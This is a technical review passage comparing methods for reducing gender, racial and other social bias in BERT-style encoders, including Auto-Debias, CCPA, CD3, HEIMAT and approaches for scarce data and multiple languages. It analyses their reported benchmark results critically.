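Auto-Debias, by Guo and colleagues, needs no training text. It takes pairs of group words, a list of stereotype words, and the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia. A prompt consists of a group word, one to five of the frequent words, and a blank, as in "she professional domestic …". The method has five steps:

1. Place each of the 5,000 words between a group word and the blank. Record the probabilities that the encoder gives the stereotype words in the blank, once for "he" and once for "she", and likewise for the other pairs.
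2. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and keep the 100 words with the largest divergence.
3. Add each of the 5,000 words to the end of each of these 100 prompts. Score the 500,000 results in the same way and keep the best 100.
4. Repeat until the prompts are five words long. With 100 prompts of each length, this gives 500 prompts.
5. Fine-tune the encoder to reduce the divergence, averaged over all 500 prompts.

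Beam search keeps only the best candidate prompts at each length, so the program scores about two million prompts instead of all 3 × 10¹⁸ possible five-word ones. But it can miss a prompt that exposes bias if the prompt's first word exposes little by itself. If "the" scores poorly alone, for example, the program never tries longer prompts that begin with "the".

The prompts that the search finds are ungrammatical. For BERT, they include "premier", "professional domestic" and "former united choice for new". Guo and colleagues point out that some contain words related to stereotypes, such as "professional" and "political". Others, such as "bulgarian domestic assisted", have no obvious connection with gender. The search finds contexts in which the encoder's predictions differ, regardless of why they differ.

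The training objective covers only the stereotype words, so the encoder can still predict "father" more often after "he" than after "she". It has no term that preserves language ability, and the only protection is to train for a single pass over the prompts at a low learning rate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that more training steps, prompts or group words can bring the SEAT score very close to zero but damage language modelling.

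The search also runs only once, on the original encoder. After fine-tuning, the same 500 prompts may no longer be the ones that expose the most bias. Full adversarial training would repeat the search and fine-tuning until new searches found little bias.

### How well Auto-Debias works

The table shows the original results for gender, averaged over five training runs. CoLA is the grammar task in GLUE.

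| Encoder | SEAT average, before | After | CrowS-Pairs, before | After | CoLA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.14 | 57.63 | 54.92 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ALBERT | 0.28 | 0.18 | 56.87 | 47.86 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.20 | 54.96 | 49.77 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

BERT's average SEAT effect size fell by more than half, but the two tests on mathematics and the arts did not contribute. Their effect sizes went from 0.25 to 0.23 and from 0.25 to 0.28. On CrowS-Pairs, the improvement was about seven of the 262 gender pairs. CrowS-Pairs uses ordinary sentences, so this small improvement may mean that training on strings like "he united domestic …" carries over only partly to normal text.

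RoBERTa lost six points on CoLA, but most other GLUE scores barely changed. Guo and colleagues suggest that adjusting word probabilities through prompts may affect the encoder's knowledge of grammar, which would explain the drop.

Auto-Debias was less effective for race in BERT. The average SEAT effect size across five racial tests fell from 0.23 to 0.18, but the effect size in one test went from −0.10 to 0.25. In ALBERT, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.17. Guo and colleagues note that words such as "black" and "white" are ambiguous, which makes racial bias harder to target than gender bias.

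Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the SEAT result. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) applied Auto-Debias to BERT, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and two encoders for Maltese. The Maltese encoders are BERTu, which is trained on Maltese alone, and mBERTu, which is mBERT trained further on Maltese.

| Encoder | CrowS-Pairs, before | After | SEAT average, before | After |
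|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.50 | 54.05 | 0.620 | 0.772 |
| mBERT | 52.53 | 57.36 | 1.030 | 0.828 |
| BERTu | 55.40 | 52.78 | 0.530 | 0.495 |
| mBERTu | 51.20 | 54.56 | 0.540 | 0.341 |

The two measures agreed only for BERTu. For the other models they moved in opposite directions, which Galea and Borg interpret as changes in "explicit" bias on CrowS-Pairs and "implicit" bias on SEAT, but random variation is another possible explanation. Their CrowS-Pairs score for BERT matches the published score that covers all nine kinds of bias, so the changes may have little to do with gender.

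Using the released code, Li and colleagues also found that BERT's SEAT average was slightly worse after Auto-Debias. Before debiasing, the two studies measured an average of about 0.62 for BERT, while the original paper reported 0.35.

The method has a further problem in Maltese, where a male doctor is "tabib" and a female doctor is "tabiba". A competent encoder should give these words different probabilities after the words for "he" and "she", so making the probabilities equal would teach it bad grammar. To avoid this, a developer would have to compare the combined probability of "tabib" and "tabiba" after each pronoun.

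### Extending the search to phrases

Auto-Debias uses one blank, so it can only compare single-token stereotypes. *General Phrase Debiaser* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends it to phrases such as "mathematical theory" and "dance art". The method collects link text from Wikipedia pages and keeps phrases whose vectors are close to those of chosen words for mathematics, art and science. Career phrases come from an earlier list. The final set has 624 phrases.

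To score a two-token phrase, the program uses two blanks and adds the scores the encoder gives each token in its blank. It converts the totals for all phrases of the same length into probabilities. In an invented example with only two phrases, "mathematical theory" gets scores of 3 and 2, and "dance art" gets 1 and 2. The totals are 5 and 3, so the probabilities are e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) = 0.88 and 0.12. Search and fine-tuning proceed much as in Auto-Debias. The encoder scores "theory" while the blank for "mathematical" is still empty, so the total doesn't reflect how well the two words go together.

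BERT's average SEAT score fell from 0.35 to 0.12, compared with 0.20 when Shi and colleagues ran Auto-Debias themselves. The average fell from 0.72 to 0.16 for ALBERT and from 0.79 to 0.52 for DistilBERT. But the four chosen topics are the same ones used in SEAT's gender tests, and the study used no other bias test. The improvement could therefore come from training on the test's subjects rather than from handling phrases. Running the method on the same topics with single words would distinguish between the two explanations.

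### CCPA: pushing pairs apart before pulling them together

Li and colleagues apply the two-stage idea to sentence vectors instead of word predictions. They argue that counterfactual pairs such as "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" are too easy to learn from. The sentences differ in one word, so their vectors are already similar, and an encoder can learn to match them without becoming fairer on harder sentences. Their method, CCPA (Contrastive learning with Continuous Prompt Augmentation), first trains a continuous prompt to make the two sentences' vectors less similar.

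During this first stage, the encoder is frozen. A small network, the prompt generator, produces three, six or nine vectors, and the program places the same vectors in front of both sentences. The same prompt can affect the sentences differently because its influence depends on the words around it. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

L(prompt) = cos(z, z′) + 0.005 × M(z).

Here z and z′ are the encoder's vectors for the two sentences with the prompt attached. The first term rewards the generator for making them dissimilar. The second is the Mahalanobis distance between z and ordinary sentence vectors:

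M(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where μ is the average vector of the training sentences without the prompt, and Σ is their covariance matrix. This distance takes into account how much the vectors normally vary. If they have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, independent direction, moving 2 units from the average counts as 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. The term therefore discourages prompts that make a sentence's vector unlike that of any normal sentence.

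The invented example below shows why some constraint is necessary. The first number in each vector represents gender, and the second represents everything the two sentences share. Ordinary vectors average (0, 5), with a standard deviation of 1 for each number.

| Effect of the prompt | Vectors | Cosine | Mahalanobis distance | L(prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 5) and (−1, 5) | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
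| Exaggerates gender | (3, 5) and (−3, 5) | 0.47 | 3.0 | 0.49 |
| Removes shared meaning | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4.1 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues describe the first stage as amplifying bias, but a prompt can also lower the cosine by removing what the sentences share. In this example, doing so satisfies the training objective far better, because a weight of 0.005 is too small to prevent it. The cosine alone therefore cannot show whether the trained prompt exaggerates gender or damages meaning.

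In the second stage, the program freezes the prompt and trains the encoder with it attached. The training goal is the sum of a contrastive loss on the pairs and the ordinary masked-word loss:

L(encoder) = L(contrast) + L(mask).

The paper prints the contrastive loss without its minus sign and accordingly describes maximising it. In practice, the algorithm must minimise the negative of this expression, because minimising the printed version would push the pairs apart.

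Separating the two vectors in each pair first can strengthen the pull that training then exerts to bring them together. When the vectors point in nearly the same direction, turning one towards the other hardly changes their cosine, so the pull is weak. The cosine changes at a rate equal to the sine of the angle between them, which is 0.14 at a cosine of 0.99 and 0.87 at a cosine of 0.5. A prompt that lowers the cosine from 0.99 to 0.5 would therefore make the pull about six times as strong. This is a plausible mechanism for CCPA, although it would work equally well whether the prompt exaggerates gender or removes shared meaning.

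### CCPA's results

The main results use the shortest prompt, with three vectors. Li and colleagues trained the encoder on only about 10,500 sentences.

| Measure | Ideal | BERT | CCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT average effect size | 0 | 0.621 | 0.249 |
| StereoSet stereotype score | 50 | 60.28 | 56.61 |
| StereoSet language modelling score | 100 | 84.17 | 84.44 |
| ICAT | 100 | 66.86 | 73.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | 50 | 57.86 | 51.57 |
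| Bias-in-Bios accuracy | 100% | 84.1% | 85.7% |
| Bias-in-Bios overall gap | 0 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Bias-in-Bios RMS gap | 0 | 14.4 points | 12.1 points |
| Bias-NLI net neutral | 1 | 0.799 | 0.883 |
| Bias-NLI fraction neutral | 1 | 0.879 | 0.932 |
| GLUE average | 100 | 79.24 | 78.98 |

CCPA reduced the largest SEAT effect sizes. The effect size for names with career and family fell from 0.932 to 0.181, but the one for names with mathematics and the arts remained substantial at 0.633. For group words with career and family, the effect size went from 0.090 to −0.317, a stronger association in the opposite direction.

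The CrowS-Pairs scores warrant some caution. The dataset has 262 gender pairs, but BERT's and CCPA's scores all match whole numbers of pairs out of 159, so they seem to cover only part of it. On 159 pairs, a model with no preference would score between about 42 and 58 in 95% of tests, so BERT's 57.86 is weak evidence of bias. Li and colleagues state that they averaged three training runs, but averages would rarely all come out as whole numbers of pairs.

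On Bias-in-Bios, the overall gap more than halved, from 1.189 to 0.544 points, but this exaggerates the improvement. The gap shrank partly because it changed direction. BERT was more accurate for men (84.7%) than for women (83.5%), while CCPA was slightly more accurate for women (86.0%) than for men (85.4%). The RMS gap fell by only about a sixth, from 0.144 to 0.121, so most of the difference in treatment within occupations remained.

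The Bias-NLI result is more impressive because, unlike MABEL, CCPA was not debiased on inference data. CCPA beat SimCSE, the undebiased control in the MABEL study, on net neutral but not on fraction neutral. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples barely changed, at 84.7%, so CCPA probably does not answer "neutral" indiscriminately.

For both tasks, Li and colleagues took BERT's scores from the MABEL paper instead of running BERT again, and matched that paper's training settings. Small differences between the two teams' setups could therefore account for some of the improvement.

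CCPA also reduced measured bias in two other encoders. DistilBERT's SEAT average fell from 0.883 to 0.152, but its language modelling score dropped from 84.75 to 81.91. ELECTRA's SEAT average fell from 0.797 to 0.421 and its ICAT score rose from 71.24 to 79.61, with little loss of language ability.

### What the prompt contributes to CCPA

Li and colleagues varied the length of the prompt and removed parts of the method in turn.

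| Version | SEAT average | Language modelling score | StereoSet stereotype score | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.621 | 84.17 | 60.28 | 66.86 | 57.86 |
| No prompt | 0.347 | 81.32 | 54.82 | 73.48 | 60.38 |
| Three prompt vectors | 0.249 | 84.44 | 56.61 | 73.28 | 51.57 |
| Six prompt vectors | 0.209 | 82.40 | 55.36 | 73.56 | 51.57 |
| Nine prompt vectors | 0.174 | 82.62 | 54.80 | 74.68 | 49.06 |
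| Three, no Mahalanobis term | 0.266 | 78.94 | 56.13 | 69.26 | 50.31 |
| Three, no masked-word term | 0.258 | 79.34 | 57.31 | 67.75 | 47.17 |
| No prompt or masked-word term | 0.424 | 61.85 | 53.98 | 56.92 | 34.59 |

Most of the reduction on SEAT does not depend on the prompt. Contrastive and masked-word training alone lowered the average from 0.621 to 0.347, about three quarters of the three-vector version's improvement.

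On StereoSet, the prompt brought no overall benefit at this length. Without it, the stereotype score was closer to 50 but the language modelling score was lower, and ICAT, which combines the two, was almost the same (73.48 without the prompt and 73.28 with it). The stronger evidence for the prompt comes from CrowS-Pairs, where the version without it scored 60.38, worse than BERT. But on StereoSet that same version was much less stereotyped than BERT, so at least one of the two tests is misleading here.

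Longer prompts lowered the SEAT score further, to 0.174 with nine vectors, but also lowered the language modelling score by about two points. Li and colleagues explain that longer prompts make training harder but also disrupt the meaning of the sentence. Nine vectors still gave the best ICAT score, because the improvement in stereotype score outweighed the loss in language modelling.

The Mahalanobis term mainly protects language ability. Removing it from the three-vector version hardly affected SEAT but cut the language modelling score from 84.44 to 78.94, below the score with no prompt, possibly because an unconstrained prompt removes meaning as well as exaggerating gender. Masked-word training also protects language ability. Without it, the contrastive loss did severe damage when there was no prompt.

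Two further experiments would clarify the prompt's role. One would replace the trained prompt with random vectors, to test whether training benefits from exaggerated bias or from any disturbance of the input. The other would test the version without a prompt on Bias-in-Bios and Bias-NLI. The table compares the versions on intrinsic measures only, so the improvements in the finished systems could come entirely from the contrastive and masked-word training.

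### CD3: searched prompts with a frozen encoder

A year later, much of the same team combined CCPA with the search from Auto-Debias. Li, Du and colleagues (2024) introduced the resulting method, CD3, in *Mitigating social biases of pre-trained language models via contrastive self-debiasing*. CD3 starts with ordinary counterfactual pairs. In place of CCPA's trained prompt vectors, it searches automatically for prompts that maximise the difference between the encoder's vectors for the two groups, then adds these prompts to the pairs.

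CD3's second stage uses a contrastive loss, as in CCPA, but trains only a plug-in adapter and leaves the encoder unchanged. CD3 also covers race, which CCPA does not. The paper reports that CD3 outperformed its baselines on gender and racial bias in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa while preserving language modelling.

### HEIMAT: asking the encoder which groups it expects

Auto-Debias starts from group words and searches for contexts that reveal a difference. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HEIMAT, which instead starts from contexts and uses the encoder to generate the group words. It needs no outside corpus or hand-written list of group words.

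In the first step, a larger language model, DeepSeek, turns six sentence templates into 20,000 prompts. A typical prompt describes a person who has driven long-haul trucks for twenty years and ends with "this person's gender is widely described as …". The program records the encoder's five most probable answers, such as "male".

For each answer, the program asks the encoder for related words through seven more templates, such as "The opposite word to male is …". The resulting list might contain "male", "female" and "masculine". The program then puts each word into the original sentence and leaves the occupation blank instead:

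- A person who works as a …, and this person's gender is widely described as male.
- A person who works as a …, and this person's gender is widely described as female.

Fine-tuning minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions for such sentences. HEIMAT's first stage reveals bias but, unlike Auto-Debias, it does not search for the prompts with the largest divergence. Skipping this search makes HEIMAT much faster. Lan and colleagues report that it took half an hour on their hardware, compared with 20 hours for Auto-Debias.

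The method still depends on human choices and outside models. Its developers wrote the templates and chose which kinds of bias to name in them. ChatGPT supplied most of the other words, and DeepSeek supplied those about professions. If DeepSeek tends to list truck drivers but not, say, midwives, the prompts will miss some stereotypes.

Another weakness of HEIMAT is that its training goal covers every word the encoder might predict, whereas Auto-Debias limits it to listed stereotype words. HEIMAT can therefore weaken legitimate associations. Lan and colleagues give the example of Christians and churches, and leave distinguishing harmful from harmless associations to future work.

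### HEIMAT's results

Lan and colleagues debiased BERT for gender and race and tested both.

| Measure | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | 58.01 | 50.00 | 58.12 | 47.48 |
| StereoSet stereotype score | 60.28 | 52.67 | 57.03 | 53.74 |
| SEAT average effect size | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.716 | 0.237 |

These are large improvements on all three tests, and the results for race are notable because many methods barely affect racial bias. BERT's GLUE average fell from 79.24 to 79.09, but the paper reports StereoSet stereotype scores without the matching language modelling scores. GLUE is only a partial substitute for those, because fine-tuning for its tasks can repair some of the damage from debiasing.

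The results also depend on when training stops. BERT's CrowS-Pairs score across all nine kinds of bias fell from 60.48 for the original encoder to 57.63 with 5,000 prompts, 57.03 with 10,000, 54.25 with 15,000 and 51.86 with 20,000. This trend doesn't suggest that the score would settle at 50 if training continued. The score of TinyBERT, a smaller encoder, fell from 58.16 to 46.22, which means it ended up rating the less stereotyped sentence as more likely in most pairs. ALBERT's score changed little, from 56.76 to 55.56, and its race score moved further from 50, from 51.36 to 53.49.

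Lan and colleagues also measured seven kinds of bias they had not targeted, to see whether the effect spread. The table includes CamemBERT, a French encoder, which they tested on a French version of CrowS-Pairs with newly written French prompts.

| Kind of bias | BERT, before | After | CamemBERT, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (targeted) | 58.01 | 50.00 | 57.01 | 52.34 |
| Race (targeted) | 58.12 | 47.48 | 53.04 | 41.74 |
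| Socioeconomic status | 59.93 | 54.07 | 59.69 | 54.29 |
| Nationality | 62.94 | 64.15 | 62.45 | 37.94 |
| Religion | 71.39 | 43.81 | 65.22 | 62.61 |
| Age | 55.23 | 63.22 | 53.33 | 52.22 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.92 | 45.24 | 52.75 | 48.35 |
| Physical appearance | 63.46 | 58.73 | 58.33 | 63.89 |
| Disability | 61.68 | 58.33 | 62.12 | 77.27 |

Lan and colleagues conclude that different biases are probably connected, so reducing the prominent ones partly generalises to others. BERT's results give some support to this, since five of the seven untargeted scores moved closer to 50. But the scores for age and nationality moved further away, and several of the test sets are too small for changes of a few points to mean much.

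CamemBERT's results are harder to reconcile with a general reduction in bias. Its average score across all nine kinds of bias improved from 57.36 to 50.69, close to the ideal of 50, but that average combines a strong preference for stereotypes about disability with a preference against stereotypes about nationality. The score for race, one of the two targeted kinds, moved further from 50. A developer using HEIMAT should therefore check each kind of bias separately, including those the prompts do not mention.

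## How the methods perform when training data is scarce

Auto-Debias and HEIMAT need no training corpus, which helps developers who have little text. Developers may also have few labelled examples for the later task, or work in a language that lacks word lists and bias tests, and a method that copes with one of these shortages can fail under another.

### How much text each method used

The table lists the text that several methods used to reduce gender bias.

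| Method | Text for debiasing |
|---|---|
| ADELE | 105 million sentences |
| SentenceDebias and FairFil | 183,060 sentences |
| MABEL | About 134,000 entailment pairs |
| ADEPT | 44,683 sentences for each gender, and 20,710 with stereotype words |
| CCPA | 10,510 sentences |
| Auto-Debias | None |

CCPA drew on the same five sources as FairFil but had about a seventeenth as many sentences. Part of this difference probably comes from how sentences were counted. Liang and colleagues, who developed SentenceDebias, took 13,750 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and describe it as the largest of their sources. At that size, five sources could supply at most 68,750 sentences, so FairFil's figure of 183,060 must include something else, perhaps sentences without group words.

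ADEPT had only 5,972 sentences each for Judaism, Christianity and Islam, less than a seventh of the number for each gender. Bias scores for religion could have shown how ADEPT performs with less data, but Yang and colleagues did not publish any.

Auto-Debias relies on word lists instead of a corpus, and these are easy to find in English but not in every language.

### Varying the amount of text

Liang and colleagues divided the WikiText-2 sentences into five parts of 2,750 and ran SentenceDebias on every combination of parts, from 20% to 100% of the text. They measured SEAT effect sizes in two versions of BERT, one fine-tuned for film reviews and the other for question answering. The average effect size kept falling as they used more text in the film review version, but fell at first and soon levelled off in the question answering version.

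Adding more pairs should bring diminishing returns when estimating a direction. If each pair's difference is the gender direction plus random noise, the error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Going from 2,750 to 13,750 pairs would divide the error by √5, or about 2.2. Dividing it by 2.2 again would take another 55,000 pairs.

The results also varied less with more text, but the design guarantees some of this. Any two combinations of four parts share three, and only one combination uses all five. When Cheng and colleagues compared FairFil with SentenceDebias on the same text, they avoided the second problem by training five times at each size. Bias and variance again fell with more data for both methods.

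FairFil did better than SentenceDebias with 20% of the corpus, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the data efficiency of contrastive learning. But FairFil also had lower average effect sizes when both methods used the full corpus, so its lead at 20% may not be due to data efficiency. If FairFil is more data-efficient, its results should worsen less than those of SentenceDebias as the corpus shrinks. Both studies also measured bias only with SEAT.

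The variety of the text matters as well as the amount. In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues kept the total at 1,080 sentences and drew them from one, two, three or four sources. Effect sizes fell as the number of sources rose. A developer limited to a thousand sentences should therefore collect them from several kinds of writing.

A developer with no corpus can use hand-written templates. When Liang and colleagues estimated the gender direction from simple templates, BERT's average effect size fell from 0.354 to 0.298. Using natural text lowered it to 0.256, so the templates achieved more than half of that reduction.

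Yang and colleagues tested three properties of ADEPT's corpus: whether each group word appears often enough, whether paired words such as "waiter" and "waitress" appear equally often, and how many sentences each group has. They used the version of ADEPT that fine-tunes the whole encoder.

| Corpus | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
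| All sentences | 62.34 | 86.67 | 52.29 |
| Without words found in fewer than 30 sentences | 61.85 | 85.98 | 53.05 |
| Equal numbers for paired words | 62.33 | 86.73 | 53.44 |
| 100 sentences per group | 60.86 | 86.49 | 53.82 |
| 1,000 sentences per group | 61.17 | 86.17 | 51.91 |
| 10,000 sentences per group | 61.55 | 86.75 | 52.29 |

The smallest corpus had the best score on StereoSet and the worst on CrowS-Pairs, where the best and worst results differ by only five of 262 pairs. Yang and colleagues nevertheless chose 10,000 sentences and applied both filters. The experiment is weak evidence about the value of a large corpus, because they stopped training after 500 steps. With batches of 32, that is about 16,000 sentences, less than one pass through the full corpus.

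More text did help in a study with longer training. In *Bridging the Fairness Gap*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025) debiased encoders with sentences written by GPT-3.5. They asked it for ten sentences containing both a group word and a stereotype word, such as "she" and "boss", then asked it to replace the group word and correct the pronouns. They discarded the 40% of sentences that a toxicity detector rated most toxic, and filtered out others that seemed poorly matched to the encoder.

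Their training goal resembles ADEPT's in equalising the distances from the two groups to the stereotype words. Bias fell and language ability improved until the corpus reached about 90,000 sentences, and then both levelled off. The final version of BERT had stereotype scores of 55.34 on StereoSet and 50.43 on CrowS-Pairs, and a language modelling score of 85.30. Generated text can therefore make up for a missing corpus, at least in English, although it may contain the generator's own stereotypes.

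Smaller sets of generated text can also work. *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs* (2024) reports training about 60 times faster than its baselines because it used less text, often with equal or better results. In BERT, however, reducing bias noticeably weakened language ability.

### Debiasing with ten examples

Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, went much further and fine-tuned BERT on 10, 50 or 100 examples. Their method has three steps:

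1. Hide the gender words in each passage and compare BERT's confidence in the male and female word of each pair. Keep the passages with the largest total difference.
2. Replace the gender words with neutral ones, such as "they" for "he", or with phrases such as "he or she".
3. Train BERT to predict only these replacements, for 30 passes over the examples.

Ten WikiText-2 passages contained 191 gender words on average, so ten examples provide more training data than the number suggests. For a fair comparison, Thakur and colleagues gave the older methods 100 examples each. The last column below is calculated from their other scores using the standard ICAT formula.

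| Method and number of examples | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 60.28 | 84.17 | 57.25 | 66.9 |
| Swapped text, 100 | 60.02 | 83.47 | 56.11 | 66.7 |
| Dropout, 100 | 60.53 | 83.81 | 55.98 | 66.2 |
| SentenceDebias, 100 | 59.22 | 84.17 | 53.82 | 68.6 |
| INLP, 100 | 58.21 | 83.39 | 55.73 | 69.7 |
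| Neutral words, 10 | 60.34 | 83.96 | 55.54 | 66.6 |
| Neutral words, 100 | 60.81 | 83.59 | 56.49 | 65.5 |
| Phrases, 10 | 59.44 | 80.31 | 54.58 | 65.1 |
| Phrases, 100 | 58.04 | 78.68 | 54.46 | 66.0 |

The paper reports that ten examples significantly reduce the tendency to favour a gender, but these gains are small. Ten examples with phrases improved the StereoSet score by less than one point and changed about seven of the 262 CrowS-Pairs items, while the language modelling score fell by almost four points. The two projection methods, SentenceDebias and INLP, have the best combined scores, which makes sense because they estimate only a few directions and do not change the encoder's parameters.

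The paper's own ICAT scores give a different ranking, with neutral words and ten examples first at 72.5. These scores do not match the other columns, even for the original BERT, which is listed at 70.3 instead of 66.9. The appendix also gives different figures for what appears to be the same training on ten passages with phrases, with a language modelling score of 84.6 and an ICAT score of 68.8, which would be a modest improvement on BERT.

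Thakur and colleagues also trained on items from StereoSet's development set. The stereotype score fell to about 58, but StereoSet is not an independent test of an encoder trained on StereoSet items. They do not claim that the method reduces bias in later tasks.

### Whether harder pairs help when text is limited

The first stage of CCPA pushes counterfactual pairs apart. Li and colleagues present this stage partly as a remedy for small corpora, because an encoder soon overfits ordinary pairs when text is limited.

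The argument is plausible because a stronger pull between the two vectors could keep each sentence useful for more passes. But the prompt cannot add subjects that are missing from the corpus. If no sentence mentions welders, making the other sentences harder adds no information about welders.

Li and colleagues compared CCPA with and without its prompt on only one small corpus, of 10,510 sentences. A direct test of their argument would repeat the comparison on corpora of several sizes. If the argument is right, the prompt's advantage should grow as the corpus shrinks.

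Thakur and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they compared the most biased WikiText-2 passages with randomly chosen ones. With ten passages, the stereotype score was 59.3 for the most biased and 60.6 for the random ones. With 100 passages, the scores were 59.4 and 59.5. The advantage of using the most biased passages shrank from 1.3 points to 0.1, as the argument implies. But the scores varied by about 0.7 points between runs, and with ten items from StereoSet the advantage was only 0.2 points.

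### Few labelled examples for the later task

Debiasing can damage an encoder in ways that fine-tuning repairs if there are enough labelled examples. The GLUE tasks offer a rough test of this, since their training sets range from about 2,500 examples to almost 400,000. The table combines the training set sizes given by Devlin and colleagues with scores from the CCPA paper, where the swapped-text and dropout encoders were trained on the same small corpus as CCPA.

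| Task | Training examples | BERT | Swapped text | Dropout | CCPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 2,500 | 64.62 | 47.29 | 47.29 | 64.93 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,500 | 89.54 | 81.22 | 81.22 | 88.65 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 5,700 | 88.24 | 40.83 | 40.87 | 88.44 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 8,500 | 56.78 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 55.91 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | 93.35 | 92.32 | 92.09 | 93.09 |
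| Question answering (QNLI) | 108,000 | 91.51 | 84.84 | 91.49 | 91.42 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 363,000 | 88.06 | 87.85 | 88.02 | 87.98 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 392,000 | 84.76 | 84.84 | 84.78 | 84.73 |

The swapped-text and dropout encoders did badly on all four small tasks but nearly matched BERT on most of the large ones. The two entailment tasks give the most informative comparison, because they test much the same skill but one has more than 150 times as much training data as the other. On RTE, the smaller of the two, both encoders answered 131 of 277 questions correctly, which is what a classifier would get by answering "not entailed" every time.

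The cause is uncertain. The problem did not show up in the encoders' language modelling scores on StereoSet. Both scored about 85.4, slightly higher than BERT, so they could still predict words. Masked-word training does not directly train the marker token's vector, which classifiers normally use, and this vector may have deteriorated. The training settings could also be the cause.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared ADEPT with Context-Debias. Context-Debias matched the original encoder on film reviews but fell well behind it on the much smaller paraphrase and entailment tasks. A developer with little labeled data should therefore test a debiased encoder on small tasks, since the damage may not show up on large ones.

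The amount of task data may also affect how much debiasing remains after fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) fine-tuned debiased encoders on datasets of different sizes and degrees of bias. At every size, the lowest bias score after fine-tuning was close to the debiased encoder's score before fine-tuning. The paper treats this earlier score as an approximate lower bound whenever the task data is biased. More labeled data can repair an encoder's language ability but is unlikely to make the encoder less biased than it was before fine-tuning.

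### Debiasing several languages at once

A developer working in a language other than English can sometimes use English text, as Lauscher and colleagues did to debias a multilingual encoder. In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead combined text in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They worked with two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R.

Researchers translated English lists of words for gender, race and religion with DeepL, and checked the Chinese and German lists by hand. They then swapped these words in Wikipedia text, using about 26.8 million tokens per language, and trained the encoders on the result. Finally, they applied Self-Debias, an existing technique that puts a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" before the input. It treats words that become more probable as suspect and lowers their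 probability.

The test was a machine translation of CrowS-Pairs. The table shows how far the stereotype score was from 50, averaged over the four non-English languages, so lower is better.

| Method | mBERT: gender | Race | Religion | XLM-R: gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.71 | 7.02 | 16.08 | 6.96 | 7.84 | 15.64 |
| Swapped text, one language | 9.97 | 9.04 | 19.26 | 3.20 | 10.76 | 10.42 |
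| Swapped text, all languages | 4.85 | 7.16 | 15.05 | 4.73 | 12.31 | 11.50 |
| Self-Debias, original | 5.81 | 7.44 | 7.05 | 3.85 | 5.33 | 12.74 |
| Self-Debias, multilingual | 2.64 | 6.39 | 10.80 | 4.59 | 8.02 | 13.34 |
| Multiple-Debias, full fine-tuning | 2.66 | 5.32 | 14.18 | 2.49 | 12.43 | 5.19 |
| Multiple-Debias, prompts | 2.24 | 5.56 | 15.86 | 5.70 | 5.93 | 9.74 |

Liang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that multilingual debiasing beats debiasing in one language. With swapped text, this holds for mBERT but not for XLM-R, where the single-language version did better on all three kinds of bias. The original Self-Debias also beat the multilingual version in every XLM-R comparison. The full method often scores best, but it combines two techniques, and the study did not test the same combination in a single language. The multilingual corpus also contains several times as much text as any single-language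 corpus.

The version of Multiple-Debias trained with prompts was the only one that improved on the original encoders in all six columns. But its improvement on religion in mBERT was only 0.22 points, and every result comes from a single training run.

The test is also imprecise. Almost all the Chinese gender scores are multiples of 0.83 points, as they would be if the test had 120 sentence pairs. With 120 pairs, a model with no preference would usually score within nine points of 50. The original mBERT was already within that range for gender in all four languages, so there was little measurable gender bias to remove. The translated sentences keep American stereotypes, which may mean little in Japan.

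Training mBERT on swapped Spanish text moved its Spanish gender score from 4.26 to 22.81 points away from 50, a change too large to dismiss. Swapping single words often breaks Spanish grammar, as the next example illustrates. That cannot fully explain the change, because the multilingual corpus also contained swapped Spanish text, and mBERT trained on it scored 3.78 points away from 50.

Self-Debias changes the words an encoder predicts but not its vectors, so this part of the method does nothing for a search engine or classifier that uses the vectors.

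### Languages with fewer resources or grammatical gender

Maltese is a harder case than German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese because it has much less text. Galea and Borg tried four debiasing methods developed for English on Maltese encoders, but first had to create datasets for measuring bias. Without such datasets, a developer cannot tell whether debiasing worked. They conclude that existing methods are difficult to apply to linguistically complex languages.

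A small amount of training text can be enough when the aim is narrow. *Transforming Dutch* (2024) trained a system to work out whom the Dutch gender-neutral pronouns "hen" and "die" refer to. Training on text with swapped pronouns narrowed the performance gap between gendered and neutral pronouns to less than 1%. With only 15 documents per pronoun, the score for neutral pronouns was above 80%. Teaching a system to handle an unfamiliar pronoun is probably easier than weakening a stereotype, which involves many different words.

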